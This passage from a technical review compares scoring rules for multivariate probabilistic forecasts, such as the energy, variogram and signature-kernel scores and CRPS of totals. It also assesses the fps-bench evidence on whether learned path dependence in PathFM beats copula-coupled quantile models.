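These rates measure how efficiently each score uses the data, and the errors being tested were deliberately small. The missing correlations were set to 0.21 with 16 quantities but only 0.0012 with 4,096, because the likelihood can combine evidence from millions of pairs. Few planners would care about a correlation of 0.0012 between two series, although millions of such correlations together can change a total.

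Marcotte and colleagues also tested larger errors that reduce profit. In their example, a manager of solar plants chooses which plants to run and how much electricity to promise for each hour of the next day, with a heavy fine for any shortfall. The researchers fitted a model to real solar data and treated it as the truth. They then distorted its forecasts in three ways and measured the lost profit. Each test used 30 past forecasts and 100 scenarios for 9,864 quantities.

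| Damage to the forecast | Loss of profit | Detected by CRPS | Detected by energy score | Detected by variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Every value multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to every value | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

CRPS detected the missing correlations no more often than chance, while the energy and variogram scores always detected them. The most expensive error was the added constant, which the variogram score can't detect and the energy score usually missed. No single score would have protected the manager against all three errors.

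### Two views of the energy score

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the energy score is sensitive enough to be useful for checking dependence. In the version of the two-region example where the errors are actually equal, a forecast that treats them as independent raises the score by 7%, from 0.798 to 0.857. Pinson and Tastu published that figure in 2013 as a sign of poor sensitivity, and many forecasters became wary of the score.

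Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, argue that the percentage change is the wrong measure, because a small change is easy to detect if it hardly varies from one forecast to the next. They repeated the 2013 experiment with 512 outcomes and 16,384 scenarios per forecast, and used the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference in score by its standard error. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation 0.3, the energy score changed by 5%, the variogram score by 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by 175%, but the three scores' test results were much closer to each other.

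When the true correlation was 0, the energy score's test statistic reached about 4, which is very strong evidence, at forecast correlations of 0.4 and −0.5. The variogram score needed 0.6 or −0.5 to reach the same level, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score needed 0.4 or −0.4. The table of weeks above shows the same pattern. The energy score changes by 0.9% and the variogram score by 30%, but they need similar amounts of data.

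In another of Ziel and Berk's tests, someone showers every morning at 6, 7 or 8, causing a spike in electricity use in exactly one of the three hours. This resembles the toy outbreaks that each peaked on a different day. A forecast that draws each hour independently from the correct marginals has no spike in about 30% of its scenarios and three spikes in about 4%. CRPS can't distinguish this forecast from the true distribution. From 32 outcomes, the energy score identified this and every other wrong forecast in the test, while the variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each missed some.

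They also made 19 year-long forecasts of real monthly airline passenger numbers, using one simple model with successive random shocks that were either independent, perfectly matched or perfectly opposed. The average CRPS was almost identical, at 28.28, 28.32 and 28.29 respectively, but the energy scores were 120.8, 197.3 and 203.2.

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, came to a less favourable conclusion. They fitted eight forecasting models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight variables in each set. They used each model in turn to generate outcomes, scored all eight models against them, and counted how often a wrong model beat the model that had generated the outcomes on a single outcome.

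| Score | Wrong model scores better |
|---|---|
| Variogram, p = 0.5 | 31% to 32% |
| Variogram, p = 1, and energy score | 39% to 42% |
| Variogram, p = 2 | 50% to 54% |

Over all the models and datasets, the average energy score of the eight models was 1.23 times the true model's. For the variogram scores with p = 0.5, 1 and 2, the ratios were 2.79, 5.30 and 78.13. The variogram score with p = 2 had the largest ratio but made the most mistakes, because a few huge values dominated its average. This supports Ziel and Berk's objection to judging a score by its percentage change. But the variogram score with p = 0.5 had a larger ratio than the energy score and also made fewer mistakes, so the choice of measure can't explain its advantage.

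Differences in the studies' settings explain much of the remaining disagreement. Ziel and Berk changed one feature of a simple distribution at a time and had many outcomes. The models that Alexander and colleagues compared differed in several ways at once, but most shared the same type of copula and differed mainly in their marginals. Their results show which score is better at ranking realistic financial models, but give little evidence about which is better at detecting wrong dependence. Marcotte and colleagues had far more variables and much subtler errors, the hardest case for any score computed from scenarios. The energy score can therefore be adequate with a few variables and hundreds of outcomes, but nearly useless with thousands of variables and a handful of outcomes.

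It also needs many scenarios to reach its full power. In Ziel and Berk's shower example, the test statistic against most of the wrong forecasts was far below its maximum with 16 scenarios. For three of those forecasts, it levelled off at about 1,000 scenarios. For the forecast with independent spikes, it may still have been rising at 16,384. The variogram score worked reasonably well with 16 or 32 scenarios, which makes it more practical for models that generate scenarios slowly.

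Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest comparing a forecast's CRPS with its energy score. If the CRPS is good but the energy score is poor, the marginals are accurate and the dependence is wrong, so the forecast is fine for separate intervals but unreliable for threshold crossings. A good energy score is weaker evidence that the dependence is right. In Choi and colleagues' tests, linking the series improved the variogram score between series by 4.7% but left the energy score almost unchanged.

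### Newer scores

To make scores more sensitive to dependence, Ziel and Berk multiply the CRPS by an energy score for the copula alone, which they calculate from percentiles. The outcome's percentiles must come from the forecast's own marginals. If those are too wide, the percentiles bunch in the middle, and a wrong forecast can score better than the right one. Ranking the percentiles across all past forecasts fixes this, but in their simulations of normal data the combined score was still less powerful than the plain energy score.

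Other scores apply CRPS to a quantity that depends on several variables. *Teger* (2026), a paper on traffic forecasting, uses a common one, CRPS-sum, which adds up all the series at each time step and scores the forecast of that sum. CRPS-sum can detect wrong correlations between series, because they give the sum the wrong spread, but it can't detect wrong dependence over time. Suppose the utility's forecast has the right correlation between regions on each day but treats different days as independent. Its CRPS-sum would be perfect, but the forecast would give the weekly total a 0.11% probability of passing 14, when the true probability is 7.5%.

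*Deterministic Prediction as Global Velocity* (2026) calculates the correlation between each pair of series within every sampled future, then uses CRPS to compare the resulting distribution with the observed correlation. This tests how well the forecast predicts how closely two stocks will move together, which an investor may care about. With a horizon of only seven steps, the observed correlation is very noisy, so the score would need many forecasts to be reliable.

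*Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (Redhead, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares whole paths with a signature kernel, a measure of similarity that takes into account the order in which the variables move. It also introduces a version for extremes, which replaces ordinary paths with a single average path so that only the extreme paths and the probability assigned to them affect the score. This version keeps every week, because scoring only the weeks in which an extreme event happened would let a forecaster win by predicting disaster every week.

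The scores were tested on artificial data with known dependence. The true distribution gets a value of 1, and a higher value means the score penalised the error. The ranges show variation over five random seeds.

| Score | Dependence over time removed | Dependence between variables removed |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| Energy score | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.01 |
| Variogram score | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 1.07 ± 0.05 |
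| Signature kernel | 1.06 ± 0.06 | 1.08 ± 0.05 |
| Signature kernel for extremes | 1.21 ± 0.19 | 1.26 ± 0.19 |

The new scores moved in the right direction, but by about as much as they varied between seeds. The result for the older scores over time also makes them look weaker than they are. Redhead and colleagues describe them as averages across time steps, and a score computed one step at a time can't detect persistence. Choi and colleagues applied the variogram score across time steps, and it improved by more than 20% when they added persistence.

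Redhead and colleagues used real electricity data from extreme weather to check whether each score ranked forecasting models in the same order as their accuracy in predicting the events. For tropical storms, the agreement (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.23 for CRPS, 0.27 for the energy score and 0.86 for the best of the new scores. For rain showers, which involve a single threshold, ordinary quantile loss did better, at 0.62 against 0.52. The results for joint events are encouraging, but the data included only three to five cases of each type of storm.

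### Scoring the event itself

If the utility mainly cares about the weekly total, it can grade the forecasts of that total. It adds up the fourteen demands in each scenario and in the actual week, then calculates the CRPS of the total. Pic and colleagues show that applying a proper score to any feature of the scenarios and the outcome gives another proper score, which grades only that feature. The variogram score, built from differences between pairs, is an example. Alet and colleagues used this approach to score regional averages and maxima, and the combined path score in *PathFM* likewise covers totals, peaks and first crossings.

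If the utility's errors are persistent and correlated between regions, the correct forecast has an average CRPS of 5.47 for the total. The forecast that treats the errors as independent has an average of 6.19, which is 13% higher. About 30 weeks are enough to detect this difference 80% of the time. A forecaster who has a formula for the joint likelihood of all fourteen errors could use that likelihood to detect the same mistake in about three weeks.

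A histogram of ranks shows what kind of mistake the forecasts make. For each past week, the forecaster finds the rank of the actual total among the sampled totals. If the forecasts are right, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. A U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are consistently too high or too low. If the forecaster treated the errors as independent, the actual total would fall outside the forecast's 80% range in 62% of weeks instead of 20%. The histogram for the total would then have a clear U shape, even though the histograms for the fourteen separate demands would all be flat.

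The Brier score grades the probability of a single event by its average squared error, and Ng and Tao used it for joint falls in employment and production. The CRPS of the total is the Brier score added up over every possible limit, so every week provides evidence about the forecast, even when the total is nowhere near 14. With the Brier score for the limit of 14 alone, it would take about 300 weeks to detect that the independent forecast is wrong. One reason is that the penalty for a missed event is at most 1, so when the event happens, a forecast of 0.009% scores hardly worse than a forecast of 1%.

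In this extreme case, counting how often the total passes 14 is faster. If the probability were 0.009%, there would be only a 0.5% chance of the total passing 14 even once in a year. If the probability is 7.5%, the total will almost certainly pass 14 at least once.

A forecaster can draw a reliability diagram for a model that gives different probabilities in different weeks. The diagram groups past forecasts by stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group. If the forecasts are reliable, the event happens after about 10% of the 10% forecasts and about 30% of the 30% forecasts.

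Reliable forecasts can still be uninformative. In the earlier example, the utility reported 7.5% every week when the true probability was 10% in heatwaves and 5.3% in mild weeks. If the two kinds of week are equally common, its forecasts will look reliable even though each one is wrong. A forecast that separates the two kinds of week gets a better Brier score, but only by 0.8%.

### How many past events a check needs

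The standard error of an observed frequency follows the same formula as for counting scenarios, with past weeks in place of scenarios. A forecaster can draw more scenarios to get more precision, but can't generate more past weeks. After two years of weekly forecasts, the standard error for a 7.5% event is 2.6 percentage points. That is small enough to rule out a probability of 0.009%, but too large to distinguish 7.5% from 5% or 10%.

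| Forecast probability | True probability | Weeks needed to detect the error 80% of the time | Events in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | about 540 (10 years) | 40 |
| 1% | 2% | about 790 (15 years) | 16 |

Measuring a 7.5% probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 100 events, or 24 years of weekly data. These figures are for independent weeks, and events that come in clusters require longer records. Pooling regions or products gives more events, but if a heatwave hits ten regions at once, they provide much less evidence than ten separate weeks.

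Many events a planner worries about are too rare to check this way. The forecaster can check milder versions, such as the total passing 8 instead of 14, but a Gaussian copula can be accurate in ordinary weeks and still understate joint extremes.

### Passing one test and failing another

A model can give the right probability for one event and a badly wrong one for another. Suppose a forecaster sets all 91 of the utility's correlations to 0.44, their average. The variance of the total stays at 94.2 and the probability of passing 14 stays at 7.5%, so no amount of data on weekly totals would reveal a problem. But the probability that the northern error jumps by more than 2 units from Monday to Tuesday becomes 2.9%, nearly 40 times the true figure of 0.08%.

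The model in Yi and Seo's *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) forecasts temperature, humidity, wind speed and two measures of air pressure at Korean weather stations up to 48 hours ahead, as a joint normal distribution with all the correlations. When they removed the correlations but kept the marginals fixed, the joint density of the actual outcomes typically fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the forecast range for the difference between the two pressures became 9 to 32 times wider.

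For a combination of hot and dry weather that happens about 0.5% of the time, replacing the learned correlations changed the Brier score by between −4.2% and +0.7%. The replacements did slightly better from 6 hours ahead onwards. The learned correlations clearly helped with the other quantity but not with this event, though the Brier score is a weak test for something so rare.

The same problem affects decisions. Redhead and colleagues simulated users who acted on the forecasts of several pretrained models and asked which scores would have picked the most useful model. The two tasks were setting the capacity of a cloud computing system and dividing money between currencies, with 20 tests of each.

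| Score | Picked the best model for cloud capacity | Picked the best model for currencies |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Energy score | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Quantile loss | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Variogram score | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Signature kernel, adapted to the task | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The variogram score was perfect on one task and useless on the other. Redhead and colleagues' score did well on both, but they built a separate version for each task from the formula for the user's gains and losses. A forecaster can't do that without knowing what decisions people will make with the scenarios.

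## Whether learned dependence beats added dependence

A forecaster who needs scenarios can join a quantile model's marginals with a copula, or use a model that generates whole futures. Comparing the two requires forecasting the same series both ways and grading the paths with the same scores. The most direct such comparison is Forecast Path Score Bench (fps-bench), which *PathFM*'s developers published with the model in October 2026.

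### Ninety-four tasks and six scores

fps-bench uses 94 of the 100 tasks in fev-bench and leaves out six whose missing values rule out some of the path scores. Every model supplies 32 paths per forecast, and six scores grade them.

| Score | What it grades |
|---|---|
| Energy score | The whole path |
| Energy score of changes | The first value, then each change from one step to the next |
| Variogram score | The distance between the values at every pair of steps |
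| CRPS of the total | The sum over the horizon |
| CRPS of the maximum | The highest value |
| CRPS of the first crossing | The step at which the path first passes a limit |

The limit in the last row is the highest value in the most recent stretch of history, which is usually as long as the forecast horizon. A path that never exceeds this limit counts as crossing it one step after the forecast ends, so paths without a crossing still affect the score.

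To combine the scores, fps-bench divides a model's loss on each task by the loss of a simple rule that repeats the last season's values. It takes the geometric mean of these ratios over all tasks and scores, and subtracts it from 1. A result of 0 means the model does as well as the simple rule overall, and 1 would be perfect. A result of 0.54 means the model's losses are typically 46% of the rule's.

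Quantile models don't produce paths, so *PathFM* builds paths for them in three ways. The independent version draws a new random percentile for every variable and step. The fully linked version draws one percentile for the whole forecast, so a path might follow the 70% quantile from beginning to end. The history-based version uses Baron and colleagues' Gaussian copula, with one correlation for each series, estimated from its past values.

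The developers also tried five other couplings with Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, and two ways of filling in values beyond the outermost quantiles. They reported each quantile model with its best-scoring combination. This slightly favors the quantile models, because a forecaster has to choose a coupling before seeing the outcomes.

### A statistical tie

| Model | Where the paths come from | Marginal score on fev-bench | Path score on fps-bench |
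|---|---|---|---|
| *PathFM*, 300 million parameters | Learned | 0.474 | 0.5458 |
| TimesFM-3 | History-based coupling | 0.490 | 0.5446 |
| *PathFM*, 126 million parameters | Learned | 0.464 | 0.5386 |
| Chronos-2 | History-based coupling | 0.473 | 0.5274 |
| Toto-2.0 | History-based coupling | 0.444 | 0.4984 |
| Sundial | Learned | 0.334 | 0.4009 |

The gap between the top two models is about 0.001 and not statistically significant (95% interval −0.010 to 0.013). Which model leads depends on how the forecaster samples. The scores in the table come from stratified paths. With 32 independent draws, TimesFM-3 led 0.5373 to 0.5341, and with 2,000 draws *PathFM* led 0.5543 to 0.5486. Every interval for the gap included zero. With 94 tasks, the benchmark can't reliably separate two models this similar unless their scores differ by more than about 0.01.

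The two leaders each did better on three of the six scores. *PathFM* was better on step-to-step changes, the variogram score and peaks, while TimesFM-3 was better on whole paths, totals and first crossings. The largest difference was on peaks, where *PathFM*'s loss was 7% lower. On totals, TimesFM-3's loss was 2% lower, so these results give a utility that cares about its weekly total no reason to switch to a generator. *PathFM*'s lead on peaks may also have little to do with dependence, because peaks often fall above the 90% quantile, the highest TimesFM-3 forecasts, and values beyond it have to be extrapolated.

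The smaller *PathFM* model (126 million parameters) and Chronos-2 (120 million) are a closer match, and *PathFM*'s training data follow the Chronos-2 recipe. *PathFM* had slightly worse marginals, but its path losses were 2.4% lower.

Models that generate whole paths don't always generate good ones. Sundial scored 0.4009, far below either leading quantile model, even when those models used the worst coupling the developers tried. Toto-1.0, which samples its forecasts block by block, scored 0.2462 and did worse than the simple seasonal rule on changes and peaks.

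### How much the coupling matters

The next table gives the scores of the two leading quantile models with six of the eight couplings, using the better method of filling in the tails in each case.

| Coupling | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully linked | 0.4602 | 0.4741 |
| Independent | 0.4747 | 0.4918 |
| Ranks of past blocks | 0.5066 | 0.5257 |
| Correlation of residuals | 0.5157 | 0.5303 |
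| Vine copula | 0.5205 | 0.5358 |
| History-based correlation | 0.5274 | 0.5446 |

TimesFM-3's score varies by 0.07 depending on how its draws are coupled, which is about 60 times its gap to the larger *PathFM*. If PathFM's developers had compared it only with independent draws from TimesFM-3, it would have led by 0.054, and learned dependence would have looked far better.

This also affects the lower places in the ranking, where TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and TiRex-2 are listed with independent draws, the best option tested for them. In Choi and colleagues' tests, adding dependence over time and between series improved TiRex-2's variogram score over time by 19%, so its fps-bench score of 0.4631 probably understates what it can do.

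On this benchmark, the simplest estimate from history beat more elaborate couplings, including one that, judging by its name, measures the correlation of residuals. The simple estimate measures the correlation of past values, which can differ greatly from the correlation of forecast errors. It may have done better because errors several steps ahead resemble each other more than one-step errors do. In a random walk, the one-step errors are independent, but the forecast errors for days 13 and 14 share thirteen daily changes, so their correlation is √(13/14), or 0.96. In that case, a correlation close to 1 is about right for neighbouring days late in the horizon and too high mainly for days far apart.

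The better way to treat the tails depended on the coupling. With history-based coupling, TimesFM-3 scored higher when sampled values could go beyond the outermost quantiles (0.545 against 0.534), but with independent draws it scored higher when they could not (0.492 against 0.475). Over 28 steps, 95% of independently drawn paths pass the 90% quantile at least once, so their peaks are usually too high. Cutting off the tails probably hides part of that error.

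### The same values, paired differently

*PathFM* and TimesFM-3 differ in both their marginals and their dependence, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of dependence. To isolate it, the *PathFM* paper keeps all 128 values that the larger model generated for each variable and step, and changes only which values belong to the same path.

| How the values are paired | Path score | Learned pairing's lead (95% interval) |
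|---|---|---|
| As the model generated them | 0.5524 | – |
| History-based correlation | 0.5321 | 0.020 (0.015 to 0.027) |
| Independently | 0.4668 | 0.086 (0.069 to 0.105) |

Learned dependence was significantly better than history-based dependence, and it was better on all six scores. This is the strongest evidence for learning, because the marginals were identical. The simple rule of one correlation per series recovered about three-quarters of the improvement over independence, and the trained network added the remaining quarter.

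This also helps explain the tie for first place. With 128 paths and history-based coupling, TimesFM-3 scored 0.5451 and *PathFM*'s marginals scored 0.5321, so TimesFM-3's better marginals add about 0.013 to its score. *PathFM*'s learned dependence adds about 0.020, slightly more than it loses on the marginals.

A forecaster might get both advantages by arranging TimesFM-3's values in the rank order of *PathFM*'s paths, much as ensemble copula coupling uses the ranks of weather simulations. In *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network*, Lakatos (2025) tried this on weather forecasts with a network that passes information between stations, trained on the energy and variogram scores together. For sunlight at 18 stations in northern Chile, arranging separately corrected forecasts in the network's rank order restored the dependence between stations better than using the ranks of the raw simulations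 or of past observations. The ensemble had only eight members, so the test gives little evidence about extremes. Choi and colleagues plan a similar approach, using small models that learn to couple the marginals of an existing quantile model.

Added dependence can also do better than the history-based rule. The rank order that Lakatos later found by direct search also beat the strongest rivals on a joint forecast of temperature and wind at 24 stations, by up to 4.0% on the energy score and 3.7% on the variogram score. fps-bench includes no coupling optimised in this way.

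### When history is short

*PathFM*'s developers also limited how much of each series the models could see, and re-estimated the history-based correlation from what was left.

| Past steps available | *PathFM*, larger version | TimesFM-3, history-based coupling | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.4343 | 0.4028 | 0.032 (0.013 to 0.054) |
| 256 | 0.5014 | 0.4895 | 0.012 (−0.002 to 0.026) |
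| 1,024 | 0.5417 | 0.5288 | 0.013 (0.002 to 0.025) |
| 8,192 | 0.5524 | 0.5451 | 0.007 (−0.003 to 0.019) |

The gap was largest with 64 steps, as one would expect if the generator benefits from what it learned on other series. If neighbouring days have a true correlation of 0.8, an estimate from 64 days is typically off by about 0.08. In the electricity example, the true probability that the total passes 14 is 7.5%, but a correlation of 0.72 would give 5.8% and a correlation of 0.88 would give 9.3%. Sixty-four days may also miss a season in which the series behaves differently.

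The result doesn't prove that dependence caused the gap, because a shorter history also makes the marginals worse, and it may have hurt TimesFM-3's marginals more. The benchmark's only fixed couplings were independence and full linking. It didn't test a fixed correlation between those extremes, which would need no history to estimate. Choi and colleagues found that a fixed correlation of 0.9 worked about as well as an estimated one.

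### Dependence between variables

fps-bench grades each variable's path separately and then averages over the variables. A model could get every region's path right, combine the regions at random and lose nothing on the headline score. In the electricity example, that model would put the probability that the total passes 14 at 3.9% instead of 7.5%.

*PathFM* reports a separate test on 35 multivariate tasks, using a variogram score for pairs of variables at the same step, where lower is better. The joint coupling estimates correlations over time and between variables from past data.

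| Model | Source of the dependence | Cross-variable score |
|---|---|---|
| *PathFM*, 300 million parameters | Learned | 0.1407 |
| *PathFM*, 126 million parameters | Learned | 0.1411 |
| TimesFM-3 | Joint history-based coupling | 0.1415 |
| TimesFM-3 | Independent | 0.1452 |
| Chronos-2 | Joint history-based coupling | 0.1461 |
| Chronos-2 | Independent | 0.1496 |
| Sundial | Learned, one series at a time | 0.1632 |

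The larger *PathFM* was significantly better than both Chronos-2 with either coupling and TimesFM-3 with independent draws. Its lead over TimesFM-3 with joint coupling was 0.6% and not significant. Joint coupling lowered TimesFM-3's score by only 2.5%, and part of that reduction may come from a different treatment of the tails.

The score compares variables only at the same step, so it doesn't measure whether a model has learned that heat reaches the north a day before the south. The developers also didn't repeat the fixed-marginal test with this score. The evidence that learned dependence beats history-based dependence therefore covers dependence over time, but not yet dependence between variables, which a planner needs to judge the risk of two regions running short together.

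### Who ran the test

*PathFM*'s developers built the benchmark and two of the models in it. At least four of the eight, Abdul Fatir Ansari, Boran Han, Xiyuan Zhang and Michael Bohlke-Schneider, also worked on Chronos-2, and Ansari and Bohlke-Schneider helped create fev-bench, which supplied the tasks. They had an interest in showing that generated paths are better, but they gave the rival models strong couplings and reported that their lead over Google's model was not significant. They have published the code and weights, but as of early December 2026, no other group appears to have checked the results or used fps-bench.

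Older comparisons from weather forecasting also favor learned dependence, though with less control over the marginals. *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) trained a network on the energy score to forecast temperature or wind speed jointly at groups of 5, 10 or 20 German weather stations. The strongest competing method took its marginals from another neural network and joined them with a Gaussian copula. For groups of ten stations, the first network's variogram score was 6% lower for temperature and 9% lower for wind.

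The temperature result is more informative because the generator's marginals are unlikely to explain its lead there. They were slightly worse, with an average CRPS of 0.79 against 0.76. However, the generator no longer beat this competing method when its only input was forecasts of the variable being predicted. At least part of its advantage came from the other weather variables in its input, which a copula fitted to past data does not use.

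### Decisions and rare events

fps-bench doesn't measure whether better paths lead to better decisions. Chen, Lerch and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning*, did test a decision. A German power producer has one megawatt-hour to sell for each hour of the day and must choose one of ten trading periods in the last three hours before delivery. For each simulated price path, the computer finds the period with the highest price, and the producer sells in the period that wins most often. The researchers compared the profits over 200 days on a scale from 0, the worst possible choice every time, to 100, the best.

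| How the producer chooses | Share of the possible profit |
|---|---|
| Generator trained on the energy score | 52.3 |
| Past forecast errors added to a point forecast | 51.8 |
| Always sell in the last period | 50.3 |
| Always sell three hours before delivery | 47.5 |

The second method adds the errors from all ten periods of a randomly chosen past day to the new forecast, so it copies the dependence of past errors without a model. It came within half a point of the generator. A third set of paths, from quantile forecasts joined by a Gaussian copula, earned less than always selling in the last period, but its marginals were also different. Among the statistical scores, the resampled errors had the best energy score and the generator had the best Dawid–Sebastiani score.

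This decision is also a weak test of dependence. A producer who must choose one period in advance and wants the highest average profit should pick the period with the highest expected price, which depends only on the marginals. Dependence would matter more to a producer who can watch the early prices before deciding, or to one who has to limit the loss over a whole day.

Rare events are a larger gap in the evidence, because 32 sampled paths seldom include one and the first-crossing score in fps-bench concerns a common event. If a series has no trend, its next 28 days have about an even chance of exceeding the highest value of the last 28. A model can score well on this and still badly misjudge the probability of a once-in-ten-years peak.

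*Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model* (2026), a paper on planning power systems for severe days, compares a Gaussian copula fitted separately for each season with a normalising flow. The flow is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic days and can also compute each day's probability density. In each of the ten years from 2001 to 2010, the flow fitted days it had not trained on better than a Gaussian model of the copula's form did. With 320 days of training data, the flow typically gave the actual day about six times the probability density that the Gaussian model did.

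Both methods nevertheless produced too many extreme days. Peak net load, the demand left after subtracting wind and solar power, passed the decade's 99th percentile about 1.7 times as often in the copula's scenarios as on real days, and 2.1 times as often in the flow's. The flow was therefore the better model of ordinary days but slightly worse on extreme ones, although the difference could come from its marginals. Its advantage on ordinary days also shrank with less data, as the ratio of densities fell from about six with 320 training days to less than three with 182. Unlike a pretrained generator, the flow learned only from one power system's record, so it gained least where history was short.
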